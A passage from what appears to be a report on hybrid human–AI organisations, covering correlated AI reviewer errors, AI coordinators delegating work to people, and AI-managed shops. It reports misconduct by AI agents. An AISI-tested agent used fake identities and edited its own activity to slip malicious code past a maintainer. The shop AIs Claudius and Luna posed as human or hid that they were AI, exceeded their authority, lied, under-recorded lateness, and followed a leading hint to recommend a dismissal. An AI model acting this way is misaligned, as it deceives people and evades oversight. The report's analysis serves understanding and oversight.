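Measured correlations between leading models are about this high. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. Each was right on 91% to 93% of the comparisons, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. Hossain and colleagues calculated that the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. Leading models from different companies shared about as many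 errors as models from the same company, so buying from different companies didn't help much. These were judgements of preference, so the correlation between missed faults could be higher or lower.

Earlier work also found that AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in all. On one set of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found shared errors even between language models and a different kind of AI judge.

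*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports even higher correlations, from 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of three older models. These figures probably exaggerate the problem, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction. Two forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing a blind spot.

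Yang and colleagues tested the idea on code by pooling reviews from three different models, which an AI agent combined into one list. Compared with GPT-5.6 Sol alone, the pool caught 1.2 percentage points more of the bugs that people had caught before merging, and 3.8 points more of those that people had missed. It cost more than three times as much. Pooling three reviews from GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better than pooling reviews from different models.

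Shared blind spots can't be the whole explanation. Of the bugs that people had caught, the mixed pool found 66.8%, while one of its members, Claude Opus 4.8, found 70.0% alone. So the combining agent was probably discarding or demoting correct findings. An organisation that uses several AI reviewers should keep their separate lists, at least until it knows how much merging loses.

A person may be a better second reviewer than another AI. The correlation between Opus 5's misses and people's is about 0.17, calculated from how often it caught the bugs that people had caught and those they had missed. If each reviewer missed 20% of faults, about 7% would get past both a person and an AI with that correlation, compared with 13% for two AIs with a correlation of 0.56. The 0.17 figure is rough because it depends on how Yang and colleagues chose the bugs and leaves out any that nobody has found yet.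 But it fits their finding that people were better at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, and AI at spotting severe bugs.

A weaker AI's errors can also be more independent, but this does not always make a group of models more accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, small models that anyone can download shared few errors with the leading ones. But a majority vote of a mix of eleven models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for the three leading models that shared many errors.

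### Testing the reviewers

An organisation can't work out how many faults its reviewers miss from the number they find. If they report ten faults this month, the work may have contained eleven or fifty.

An organisation can plant errors to learn more about how well its reviewers find faults. If the charity's trustees slip 20 faults into a batch of meal plans, such as a nut sauce for a client with an allergy, and the reviewer finds 14, her catch rate is about 70%. With so few planted faults, though, the true rate could plausibly be from 48% to 85%. The batch also needs plenty of sound plans so that the trustees can count false alarms, and somebody must remove every planted fault before the plans reach the kitchen.

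Planted faults are useful only if they are about as hard to find as real ones. Invented errors tend to be obvious, so it is better to reuse mistakes the organisation has made. Yang and colleagues recommend that software teams build such a test from their own past bugs, and Pereira and colleagues advise testing an AI reviewer on known faults before using it. An organisation can also test people and AI on the same faults to see whether they miss different ones.

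Blind re-review can estimate how many faults remain without anyone planting errors. A second reviewer examines a sample of the same work without seeing what the first one concluded. If the first finds 30 faults, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists, they have found 36 in total. The second reviewer found 18 of the first one's 30, or 60%. If she catches 60% of all faults, her 24 imply a total of 40, so about four remain. This estimate assumes that the reviewers' misses are unrelated. Two AI reviewers that miss the same faults would produce long, nearly identical lists, and the calculation would suggest that almost nothing was left to find. Re-review by a person, or planted errors of the kind that AI tends to miss, would help to expose these shared misses.

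Rotation means moving reviewers between teams or AI systems every few months. A newcomer has not learned to overlook a system's usual mistakes. She also has no habit of trusting it, so rotation may reduce automation bias. But she knows less about the work. The volunteer who knows which street floods is a better reviewer of that town's routes than a stranger, so the charity might rotate only one of two reviewers at a time.

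Paying for confirmed faults gives reviewers a reason to keep looking. Somebody else has to confirm each fault, or reviewers will be paid for false alarms, and serious faults should earn more than spelling mistakes. This kind of payment also works less well as the AI improves. Suppose examining a plan takes £2 worth of a reviewer's time and she gets £50 for each fault. Looking pays only if she finds a fault in more than one plan in 25. If the AI makes one mistake in 100 plans, she would do better to stop reading. The organisation can pay her for her time as well, or plant faults and pay for them at the same rate as real ones, so that there is always something to find.

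### A maintainer who refused

In July 2026 an AI agent tried to get malicious code past a person reviewing changes to an open-source project. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could solve a hacking challenge, with some safety filters switched off and access to the internet. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5, targeted a real project unrelated to the test. It researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, and created several false identities to press one of them to approve the code. When somebody publicly challenged the pull request, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

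The maintainer was in a good position to review the code adversarially because they had not written it, could read both the code and the messages recommending it, and had the right to reject it. The supporters were all the same AI agent, so their agreement was worth no more than one opinion, and a reviewer who counted recommendations would have been easier to fool than one who read the code.

AISI does not treat the refusal as a reliable safeguard. It says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. We also can't infer from one refusal how often maintainers approve malicious code, since a successful attack might stay hidden. A project could measure this by including harmless imitations of such an attack among its planted errors and giving them to reviewers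 on a busy day.

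## How can an AI divide up work and assign it to people?

In a hybrid organisation, an AI coordinator may decide how to divide up the work and who should do each piece. Many of the methods it can use are older than language models and come from research on human computation, in which ordinary software divided a job among people online and combined their answers.

### From a goal to finished work

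Suppose the charity's trustees want to start delivering meals in a second town within six weeks, and ask the AI coordinator to get everything ready. That request is too vague to assign, because nobody could say when it was finished. The coordinator has to split it into tasks with results that somebody can check, such as a signed agreement to use a kitchen, eight drivers with valid licences, and a directory of local services for the new clients.

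In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) turn this into a rule they call contract-first decomposition. An AI coordinator may hand over a task only if there is a precise way to verify the result. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to verify, the coordinator splits the task again. The rule works well for the kitchen but badly for "make the new volunteers feel welcome". That task splits easily into sending a letter and arranging a lunch, but both could happen without anybody feeling welcome. It would be better to give the whole task to one person whose judgement the trustees have confidence in.

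The AI coordinator then records which tasks depend on others. Suppose recruiting drivers takes 14 days, planning their routes takes another 2, and getting the kitchen inspected takes 10. If recruitment and the inspection start together, the service can open after 16 days. A three-day delay in recruitment would postpone the opening by three days, while the same delay to the inspection would not affect it. The AI coordinator should therefore follow up on recruitment first.

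For each task, the AI also decides whether to do the work itself, pass it to another AI agent or ask a person. A person may do the task better or be the only one physically able to do it, for example if it involves climbing stairs, or the law may require a person to approve it. People usually reply more slowly than software, and everything that depends on their answer has to wait, so it makes sense to ask them early.

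To assign a task, the AI coordinator first rules out anyone who doesn't meet an essential requirement, such as having a driving licence or being free on Tuesday, and then compares the past work of those who remain. If it always chooses the best person, nobody else gets any practice. Tomašev and colleagues suggest sometimes giving junior staff tasks slightly beyond their skills, with AI providing less help as they improve.

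The AI coordinator next writes the instruction, which the person reads before agreeing to the task. She can accept, refuse or propose a change. If she hasn't replied by a set time, the coordinator asks somebody else instead of assuming that she agreed. When she delivers the work, someone else compares it with the evidence that the instruction requires. The coordinator then pays her, or covers her expenses if she is a volunteer, and starts any task that was waiting for the result.

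When a task fails, the right response depends mostly on whether anyone can undo the damage. The AI coordinator can automatically reassign tasks if a volunteer stops answering messages, but if a volunteer has emailed clients' medical details to the wrong address, the coordinator should stop the task and call a person. Tomašev and colleagues also recommend a waiting period between reassignments, so that a task doesn't bounce between two people who are barely qualified for it.

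For a short task with little at stake, the whole procedure can take more effort than the task is worth. Finding out whether the hall has a kettle, for example, doesn't require a written agreement.

### What the instruction should contain

When an AI coordinator gives a volunteer a task, its message has to contain more than a colleague's would, because the volunteer may have only the message and no chance to ask about the task over coffee. The message below assigns part of the work on the directory.

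| Field | What the volunteer reads |
|---|---|
| Purpose | We are making a directory so that housebound people in the new town know which shops can help them. |
| Output | A "yes" or "no" for each of these 20 shops: does it deliver to people's homes? |
| Deadline | Thursday at 6 p.m. We expect this to take about 40 minutes. |
| Evidence of completion | For each shop, a link to the page where you found the answer, or the name of the person you spoke to |
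| Limits | Please don't spend any money or mention any client by name. |
| Whom to ask | The charity's manager, on this number |
| Right to refuse | You can say no, or stop partway, without giving a reason. We will still offer you other tasks. |

The evidence a volunteer is asked for should be easy to provide honestly and hard to invent. The person volunteers can ask about an instruction must be able to change it, or that person can only repeat it to them. The right to refuse a task means little if the AI coordinator quietly sends fewer tasks to people who use that right, so somebody should check whether it does.

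An AI coordinator may write poor instructions because it knows a lot. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of an authority gradient from aviation, where large differences in rank or experience between crew members can cause errors. The senior person leaves things out because she assumes the junior one knows them, and the junior one doesn't like to ask. An AI coordinator could reduce this risk by asking volunteers what is unclear before they start.

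### Soylent

*Soylent* (Bernstein, Little and colleagues, 2010), the best-known early system for dividing work among strangers, was an add-in for Microsoft Word. It let a writer send a passage to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, who would shorten or proofread it.

About 30% of what workers produced on open-ended tasks like these was poor. Some workers did as little as possible. One, given a paragraph full of errors to proofread, corrected only one spelling mistake. Others did too much. One worker who was asked to reword a phrase put ten alternatives for one word into the same sentence.

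Bernstein and colleagues dealt with both problems by splitting each job into three stages, which they called find-fix-verify. To shorten a paragraph, ten workers first mark passages that could be shorter, and the software keeps any passage that at least 20% of them mark. Five workers then rewrite each passage. They see the whole paragraph but can change only the marked part. Finally, five new workers vote on the rewrites, so nobody votes on their own.

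Finding errors and fixing them are separate tasks because a worker who does both will tend to choose the easiest error. If another group has already marked a difficult sentence, somebody has to fix it. The split also lets the software identify which rewrites are competing answers to the same problem.

In a test on five texts with 49 errors, the workers found 33, and the corrections that won the vote fixed 29 of those. Word's grammar checker found 15. Workers shortened other texts to between 78% and 90% of their original length, at an average cost of $1.41 a paragraph. The work typically took about two minutes, but the writer waited another 18 for workers to accept the tasks. According to Aniket Kittur's introduction to a reprint of *Soylent*, methods such as paying workers to be on call had cut recruitment time from minutes to seconds by 2015.

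Bernstein and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that workers were better at checking than at writing. When the task was proofreading, 28 of the 62 suggested corrections were ungrammatical, but voters nearly always picked a good one. When the task was shortening text, voters caught only 19 of 37 ungrammatical rewrites and rejected 15 sound ones. The proofreading voters had to choose the best option, while the shortening voters had to flag every bad one, which may be harder. An AI coordinator might therefore get better checking by offering people several versions and asking which is best.

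Soylent's failures also show what can go wrong when dividing up work. Two workers shortened different parts of one sentence at the same time, and the results didn't fit together, because the software had treated two connected tasks as independent. In another test, office staff and students wrote their own instructions for the workers. One task asked for a picture and proof that its licence allowed free use, but some workers only found a picture. It is safer to ask for one output per instruction, or to block submission until the worker has met the second requirement.

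A language model can now proofread a paragraph in seconds, so few people would pay a crowd to do it. But the three stages also suit work that still needs people, such as finding hazards in a kitchen and agreeing how to remove them.

### How many people to ask

Soylent relied on several people answering independently, and each extra person adds to the cost. The directory shows how an AI coordinator can get the same accuracy with fewer answers.

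Suppose the directory contains 600 yes-or-no facts, each volunteer is right 85% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. With one answer per fact, about 90 entries will be wrong. If three volunteers check every fact and the majority wins, the chance of a correct entry is

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 93.9%,

which leaves about 36 wrong entries. But this takes 1,800 answers, and most of the third answers change nothing, because a third volunteer can't outvote two who agree.

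The AI coordinator can therefore ask two volunteers first and bring in a third only when they disagree. They disagree on 2 × 0.85 × 0.15 = 25.5% of the facts, or 153 of them. That makes 1,200 + 153 = 1,353 answers in total, and the accuracy doesn't change. At two minutes an answer, the volunteers save about 15 hours. The directory takes longer to finish, though, because the third volunteer can't start until the first two have answered.

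In about 23 of the 36 remaining errors, the first two volunteers disagreed and the third sided with the one who was wrong. If the AI coordinator could send the 153 disputed facts to someone who always knew the answer, such as each shop's owner, only 13 or 14 errors would remain.

All of this depends on the volunteers' mistakes being unrelated. Suppose out-of-date web pages mislead every volunteer on 60 of the facts. Each volunteer is right on 94.4% of the other 540, and so is still right 85% of the time overall. A majority of three now gets only 89.2% right, which leaves 65 errors, and adding more volunteers can't raise accuracy above 90%.

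The AI coordinator could easily miss this, because shared mistakes make people agree more. The first two volunteers would disagree on only about 57 facts instead of 153. If the coordinator assumed their mistakes were unrelated, it would conclude that each volunteer was right about 95% of the time, and it would trust the directory more instead of less.

Planting some facts with known answers would help to reveal the problem, as planted errors do for reviewers, provided that web pages are misleading about some of those facts. Having the second volunteer phone the shop may be even better, since two people who use different sources are less likely to make the same mistake. Replacing the volunteers with AI agents would probably not make the errors independent, because leading models share many errors.

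### Flash organisations

Find-fix-verify works when someone can list the stages in advance. This is hard when designing a new product, because the first prototype often changes what needs doing next.

In *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams* (2014), Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues moved crowdsourcing from small tasks to teams of paid experts, with software managing the handoffs between them. When some of the same researchers tried such teams on open-ended goals, the teams kept failing because nobody could plan all the tasks beforehand. In *Flash Organizations* (2017), Valentine, Retelny and colleagues therefore gave online workers an organisational structure of roles, teams and hierarchy that could change during the project.

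The software, Foundry, recorded each task's expected duration, what it needed from other tasks, what it had to produce for them, and the one person responsible for it. When a leader added a role, Foundry emailed everyone who had passed a test of the relevant skill. The first to respond had ten minutes to read the details and decide whether to accept. Foundry then showed the new member an introduction of up to five minutes, which covered the organisation's purpose and the tasks that came before and after theirs.

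Any member could copy the plan, change it and send the changes to the person one level above them for approval, much as a programmer submits a pull request. Members could propose a new task, a later deadline or even a different team structure.

Three leaders from outside the research team each had six weeks to complete a project. One produced an app for ambulance crews to report injuries to a hospital on the way there, another a storytelling card game, and the third a website for planning workshops. All three finished on time, and outside experts judged the results acceptable. Altogether, 93 workers completed 639 tasks in 3,261 hours, at a cost of about $89,000. Automatic hiring took 14 minutes on average.

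The organisations made 566 changes to their plans. Team leads proposed about two-thirds of them, and the overall leaders and other workers proposed the rest. For example, the card game's leaders hired twelve poets to write verses for the cards, noticed that the verses differed in tone, and created a role for another poet to make them match. A coordinator with a fixed list of tasks could not have added that role. But some workers thought that the freedom to make changes had become a substitute for planning.

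The study shows that strangers can complete complex projects this way. It had no comparison group, so it can't show that an ordinary company would have done the work more slowly or less well. People made all the important decisions, while the software advertised jobs, tracked tasks and merged changes. In their 2025 book *Flash Teams*, Valentine and Bernstein recommend using AI to help recruit, adapt and manage such teams. An AI coordinator goes further if it decides that the project needs another worker and hires one.

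### Calling on a person as if calling on software

AI agents often use the Model Context Protocol, a standard that lets them call on software such as a calendar or a database. Each piece of software comes with a description of what it does and what information it needs. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes people to an AI in a similar way. The paper stresses that "tool" refers to how the AI calls on a person and is not meant to reduce that person's authority.

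The description covers the person's capabilities, information and authority, and is based on their answers to eight questions about themselves. One sample profile describes a traveller who can plan simple trips, is often unsure what she prefers, leaves most decisions to the AI but makes the major ones herself, and shares as little personal information as possible.

The AI splits the goal into tasks and labels each one as work for itself or for the person. It has eight reasons to involve her:

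- her capabilities, when the task needs a decision, a new idea or an action in the outside world;
- her information, when it needs professional knowledge, private facts or personal preferences;
- her authority, when somebody has to take responsibility or give permission.

The AI keeps a list of finished, current and waiting tasks. At the start it explains the goal and how it and the person will work together, and at the end it asks for the person's approval.

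Tang and colleagues tested this with 32 people, half planning trips and half outlining stories. Each person had 15 minutes for each of two similar tasks. In one, the AI led and called on them as a human tool. In the other, they directed an ordinary chat assistant with the same software tools. Both versions ran on GPT-4o. Trip plans scored 86.7% for accuracy when the AI led and 72.7% when the person did. A language model gave the stories average scores of 68.4 when the AI led and 58.6 when the person did. When twenty human raters compared the stories in pairs, the AI-led stories won 61% of their comparisons and the others won 37%. People reported less mental effort on the stories when the AI led, but the difference for trips could be due to chance.

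The gains are large for a small experiment, but they don't show that an AI can assign work to a team. The person the AI called on was also its client, and asking a traveller whether she prefers a cheap hotel is much easier than persuading a volunteer to spend 40 minutes on the phone for somebody else. Human Tool also came with detailed rules for guiding and encouraging people, which may account for part of the improvement. Since the AI never worked alone, the experiment can't show synergy. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might need less help from the person or use that help better.

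People can also misjudge their skills when they answer the questionnaire. For matching volunteers to tasks, a record of their past work would be safer than their opinion of their own skills, such as driving.

### Treating each handover as an agreement

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, a proposal from Google DeepMind that includes no experiment, covers what happens when one person or AI agent delegates work to another. Tomašev and colleagues argue that delegating a task also transfers some authority and responsibility, and that it requires a basis for trust.

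How much authority to transfer depends on the task. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the AI coordinator consider, among other things, how serious a failure would be, whether anyone could reverse it, how easily someone could verify the result, and how much sensitive information the work requires. A volunteer could book a hall with free cancellation on her own authority, but should refer a two-year kitchen lease to the manager.

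Reputation is a public record of past work, while trust is one party's belief that another will do a particular task as intended and within the task's limits. A cook with an excellent reputation might still not be trusted to plan the menu for clients with allergies. Reputation can also mislead, because someone who accepts only easy tasks will rarely fail.

Responsibility passes along the chain of agreements. If the charity's AI coordinator hires a caterer and the caterer hires a driver, the caterer answers for the driver's work and can't simply blame him. (Whether an AI coordinator can itself be responsible for anything is a legal question for a later section.)

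The agreement is supposed to protect both sides. It should say what the contributor receives if the AI coordinator cancels the task, when either side can renegotiate, and how closely the coordinator will monitor the work. A third party holds the payment until somebody has verified the result, and then the contributor receives it. A panel of human experts or AI agents can settle disputes.

Other parts of the proposal fit people less well. Tomašev and colleagues want contributors to put down a deposit, which they lose if the work fails. That is a lot to ask of a freelancer waiting for £20. They also want mathematical proofs that a contributor has carried out a computation correctly, but such a proof can't show that a volunteer knocked on Mr Khan's door.

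Human Tool helps an AI decide when to interrupt somebody and what to ask, and it treats authority mainly as a matter of which decisions that person wants to keep. *Intelligent AI Delegation* treats authority as something the AI coordinator grants with each task and can withdraw. Human Tool is probably enough for a quick question about the manager's preferences, but the charity would need something closer to an agreement for paid work by a stranger. A description of the driver's skills doesn't cover what happens if the AI coordinator cancels his shift an hour before it starts.

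Tomašev and colleagues also worry that if most requests come from an AI, people on a team may feel micromanaged and lose touch with one another because they no longer need to talk. As a partial remedy, the AI coordinator could give some tasks to groups or pass them through a person. At the charity, it could ask the volunteers on one street to agree among themselves who cooks and who drives, although this might be slightly less efficient than its own plan.

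### Does splitting work hide its purpose?

The main objection to dividing work this finely is that workers may not know what they are helping with. Suppose one person photographs the back entrance of a jeweller's shop, another notes when the staff leave, and a third hires a van. Each task is legal and easy to check, and none of the three has to know that they are preparing a burglary. Contract-first decomposition makes this more likely, because it keeps splitting tasks until each is easy to verify.

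Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that a project's harmful purpose may become visible only when somebody combines the results of its tasks, and that a criminal can split up a project to hide that purpose. A person or AI screening each task separately may therefore find nothing wrong.

Hiding the purpose of a task can also do harm when everybody means well. A volunteer who reads only "pack twelve bags without sauce" may add a sachet of sauce to one bag as a treat. If she knows that a client has a peanut allergy, she will leave the sauce out, and she may also notice that the biscuits contain peanuts.

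An AI can address this by telling people what the work is for, which is why the purpose comes first in the instruction. In the flash organisations, the introduction took under five minutes, and half of the tasks lasted more than three hours. When tasks are much shorter, the AI can introduce the work once per person instead of before every task. If 30 volunteers share the directory's 1,353 two-minute answers, one five-minute introduction each adds two and a half hours to about 45 hours of work. An introduction before every answer would add 113 hours.

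An AI coordinator sometimes has good reasons to disclose less. Explaining why a client needs a meal without peanuts may reveal her medical history, so the instruction might mention the allergy but not her name. Knowing the purpose can also bias an answer. If volunteers know the charity badly wants more shops that deliver, they may record a hesitant "sometimes" as a "yes". To prevent this, the coordinator could explain what the directory is for and say that a wrong "yes" would leave somebody without their shopping.

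A more serious problem is that the stated purpose may be false. The burglar can tell the photographer that the pictures are for an insurance survey. Disclosure therefore protects people much better against a careless coordinator than against a dishonest one. To guard against dishonesty, contributors need a way to check the purpose themselves, such as a named person who will confirm it, a view of the project's other tasks, and a way to contact the people doing them. At the charity they can phone the manager, but checking is much harder in the online marketplaces where AI agents hire strangers, because contributors there may not know who is behind the request.

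## What happened when AI systems managed people?

Companies used software to direct their staff long before an AI could write an instruction or understand a reply. The largest studies are of software that does one part of a manager's job, such as handing out tasks or interviewing applicants. AI has done nearly the whole job in only a few places, including a shop and a café. Those cases can show what an AI manager might do, but not how often AI managers in general would do it.

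### Algorithmic management

The OECD study *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu, 2025) surveyed more than 6,000 managers in six countries. About 90% of American firms used software to instruct, monitor or evaluate their staff, compared with an average of 79% across France, Germany, Italy and Spain, and 40% in Japan. These shares include simple tools, so a firm that uses software only to track working hours may count as much as one where software sets everybody's shifts.

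The managers often said the software improved their decisions. They also worried that nobody was clearly accountable for its mistakes, that they couldn't easily follow its reasoning, and that it did too little to protect workers' health. The survey is good evidence that these tools are widespread but weaker evidence that they work, because the managers were assessing their own decisions and nobody asked the people they managed.

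*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with workers who fetched products from the shelves of a warehouse run by the Chinese company Alibaba. For 15 days, half of the workers got their lists of products from a machine that seemed to use an algorithm, and half got them from a person. The same rule produced both sets of lists, but the workers who used the machine thought the process was much fairer, by about one standard deviation, and worked 16% to 18% faster. A second experiment with different warehouse workers had much the same result.

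Because the machine and the person used the same rule, the machine can't have matched workers to tasks any better. The workers presumably suspected that a person would keep the easy lists for friends. If so, the gain depended on what they believed about the software, and it could disappear if they found out the software also favoured some workers.

People seem to trust software less when it judges them. For *Understanding perception of algorithmic decisions* (2018), Min Kyung Lee asked people online to react to imagined decisions by a manager or an algorithm. They considered the two equally fair at assigning and scheduling work, but the algorithm less fair at hiring and evaluating people. Few of them could have used an AI able to discuss its reasons, so attitudes may have changed since.

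*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid et al., 2023) pooled 94 samples with more than 23,000 people and found no evidence that electronic monitoring improved performance. Monitoring was associated with slightly more stress. Workers minded it less when their employer was open about it and kept it less invasive. These results are averages across many kinds of work, so monitoring may still help in some of them.

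Workers also learn to get round the software. Möhlmann and Zalmanson's *Hands on the Wheel* (2017) describes Uber drivers who logged off together so that the app would detect a shortage of drivers and raise the fare. Bloomberg reported in 2020 that drivers near Chicago had hung smartphones in trees outside a Whole Foods shop, because Amazon's software seemed to offer deliveries to the nearest phone. These cases don't show how common such tricks are. The drivers needed them because the software couldn't process excuses. Newer AI managers can, and one accepted nearly every excuse it was given.

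### Interviews and a joint manager

The best evidence on language models as managers comes from job interviews. In *Voice AI in Firms* (2025), Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned about 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs in the Philippines to an interview with a human recruiter, one with an AI that spoke to them, or a choice between the two. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, even when the AI had done the interview.

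Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12% more likely to get an offer, 18% more likely to start the job and 17% more likely to be working there a month later, although recruiters had predicted that the AI would do worse. The extra recruits seem to have stayed about as long as the others, which suggests that the recruiters had better information and were not just being more generous. Reports of gender discrimination fell by nearly half. When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI, though some may have just wanted a convenient interview time.

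With so many applicants and random assignment, the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. But the AI only had to hold one short conversation on a fixed set of topics, and a person then made the decision. The result supports having an AI conduct interviews for this kind of job, though it provides little evidence of how well an AI would manage the same people for six months.

The Inspira trial came closer to daily management. One group of workers had an AI manager, another had a human manager and a third had both. The third group planned their work ahead 72% of the time, compared with 44% and 45% for the groups with only one manager. The sample was very small, so this is weak evidence that the two managers worked better together. If each group had ten people, three people switching from never planning to always planning would raise the average by 30 points, more than the whole difference.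 Planning ahead also doesn't guarantee good work, and workers might be more likely to write a plan for tomorrow simply because two managers ask about it.

### From a vending machine to a shop

Andon Labs, a start-up founded in 2023, gives AI agents real businesses to run and publishes what goes wrong. In Project Vend, which it ran with Anthropic, a version of Claude nicknamed Claudius managed a small shop in the lunchroom of Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that Claudius had lost money, claimed to be a human in a blue blazer, and let staff talk it into selling tungsten cubes at a large loss.

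Anthropic and Andon Labs then gave Claudius newer models and better tools, and it ran the shop better. But after a report of shoplifting, it offered to pay somebody $10 an hour to act as a security officer. That is below California's minimum wage, and Claudius had no authority to make the offer.

Claudius had customers but no employees. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company's network of AI-run vending machines was still small enough for people to monitor almost every customer interaction by hand. In the later experiments, human staff depended on the AI for their shifts and instructions.

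Andon Market, a gift shop in San Francisco, opened on 1 April 2026. Its manager is Luna, an AI agent that runs on Anthropic's Claude models. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and told Luna to make a profit. It gave Luna a budget of $100,000, a company card, a phone, email, and access to the internet and the security cameras. According to News Anyway's *Luna AI Firing Decision Exposes the Passivity Problem at AI-Run Stores* (2026), a separate program compares Luna's actions with its instructions and alerts Andon Labs' staff, who can step in.

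*On Running a Real Business*, an Andon Market blog post written in Luna's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. Luna refers broken tools and doubts about strategy to the "Board", meaning Andon Labs' staff. The post is the shop's own publicity, and a poor substitute for the log of who decided what that a commenter on Hacker News had asked for.

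Luna advertised jobs, held about 20 interviews of 5 to 15 minutes each, and chose whom to hire. It turned down physics and computer science students because they had no retail experience. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, a human recruiter would have reviewed those rejections. Andon Labs is formally the employer and guarantees the workers' pay. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying that, "for now", nobody's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone.

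According to a summary of Andon Labs' *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, Luna didn't tell applicants that it was an AI when it judged that doing so would make hiring harder. When one applicant remarked that the camera was off, Luna replied that it was an AI and had no face. But another applicant could have accepted a job without knowing that their manager would be an AI.

Luna was unreliable at scheduling. It failed to book anyone to work on the shop's second day, and it once arranged for a technician to meet an Andon Labs employee early on a Sunday, when the employee wasn't due to work. Moneywise reports both mistakes, and also that Luna often promised more than it could deliver and sometimes lied.

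Success, a business magazine, claims that Luna paid the women it hired $2 an hour less than the man. With only two or three employees, the pay figures alone can't show whether the difference was due to experience, negotiation or bias. Before opening a second shop, an employer would still want to know how Luna set the rates.

The magazine also reports that Luna saw an employee on camera checking a phone during a quiet hour, and changed the staff handbook as a result. A strict human manager who walked past might do the same, but she can't watch every quiet hour, while an AI with access to the cameras easily could. A rule against phones that a human manager enforces now and then could become much harsher under an AI, even if nobody rewrote it.

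Employees and Andon Labs described the company's AI managers, including Luna, as "kind, but sometimes dumb", according to The Hustle's *What happens when your AI boss is kinda dumb?*.

### The dismissal

In July 2026 Luna recommended dismissing one of its workers. *Claude Was Put in Charge of Human Workers—and Fired One* (Perrigo, 2026) broke the story in TIME on 14 August, the day Andon Labs published its own account. The worker's name is not public, but another employee confirmed the dismissal to a reporter who visited the shop for Pirate Wires' *The First Human Fired by AI*.

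The shop at first had no rules for its staff. When Andon Labs asked about this, Luna immediately wrote a full handbook. Under its lateness policy, three unexcused late arrivals within 30 days would lead to a formal written warning, and more could lead to dismissal (The Star, *A real-life Terminator*, 2026, quoting Andon Labs' account). The handbook then "disappeared" from Luna's memory.

The worker was late for 17 of 23 shifts, and once opened the shop 68 minutes late when working alone. At that rate, a manager who applied the policy would have reached the third late arrival after about four shifts, but Luna excused the lateness. Mint's *First time an AI boss fires a human?* quotes Luna telling the worker, who had sent a message promising to arrive at 10.45, that there was no need to rush. The worker clocked in at 11.08. TechFeed, in a digest of a report by The Decoder, says Luna formally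 recorded only six of the 17 late arrivals.

Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the handbook. Luna found it and proposed a documented verbal warning, saying that dismissal would be premature because the file showed no earlier formal step. An Andon Labs staff member then told Luna that several conversations with the worker had already taken place offline, and asked it to consider whether the worker was "really the right fit". Luna then recommended ending the worker's employment, and people at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

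*In a first, AI boss fires human employee in US* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Andon Labs' chief executive, Lukas Petersson, admitted to TIME that this was "a leading question". Luna's log also describes an incident after the decision, when the worker left the shop open and empty. Luna ordered the worker to come back at once and noted that the incident supported "the separation already greenlit", though it happened too late to have been a reason for the decision.

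The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* reports that Luna ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but Andon Labs' announcement names Claude Opus 4.8. The article also says Luna had spent months arranging training and issuing warnings, but those warnings are hard to reconcile with Luna's own statement that no formal step was on file. The Next Web may have counted the offline conversations as Luna's warnings.

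Judging by the logs, it is misleading to say that an AI fired somebody. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, Andon Labs kept formal authority, since its staff had to approve the dismissal. The staff also had much of the real authority, because they knew about the earlier conversations and Luna did not. Luna's own reading of the evidence had led to a verbal warning. The case is better evidence that an AI manager will change a serious recommendation when somebody senior hints at the answer.

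Andon Labs replayed the scenario with seven leading models and said most would have made the same decision. This makes it less likely that the result was a quirk of Opus 4.8. But if the replay included the staff member's hint, it may mainly show that most models follow hints. A more informative test would give the models the same file with the hint, without it, and with a hint that the worker deserved another chance.

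Petersson told reporters that the AI had not been more ruthless than a person, and he thinks a human manager would have dismissed the worker much sooner. Felix Carson, who still works at the shop, agreed that a person would have acted sooner. But he called being managed by an AI "nauseating" and said he was there because he needed work, according to Mint's *In a first, AI boss sacks employee at San Francisco retail store*. Carson also described Luna as lenient, so a kinder AI probably wouldn't change his mind.

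Leniency can also make workers who arrive on time resent those who don't, and customers who find the door locked may not return. Petersson told TIME that Luna's approach to management had contributed to the shop's losses. Its balance fell by $38,814 in five months, from $100,000 to $61,186. Rent for those months was $37,500, so if it came out of the same account, sales almost covered the other costs. In that case, leniency can explain only part of the loss, and a new shop might well have lost as much under any manager.

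Petersson expects future models to be less lenient, because developers increasingly train them to pursue goals. He finds this worrying if the models can also fire people. The evidence so far is mixed. News Anyway describes another late arrival in July, when Luna was running on the newer Claude Fable 5. An employee warned that they would be half an hour late and then opened the shop 91 minutes late, which Luna recorded as "no issue".

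### The café in Stockholm

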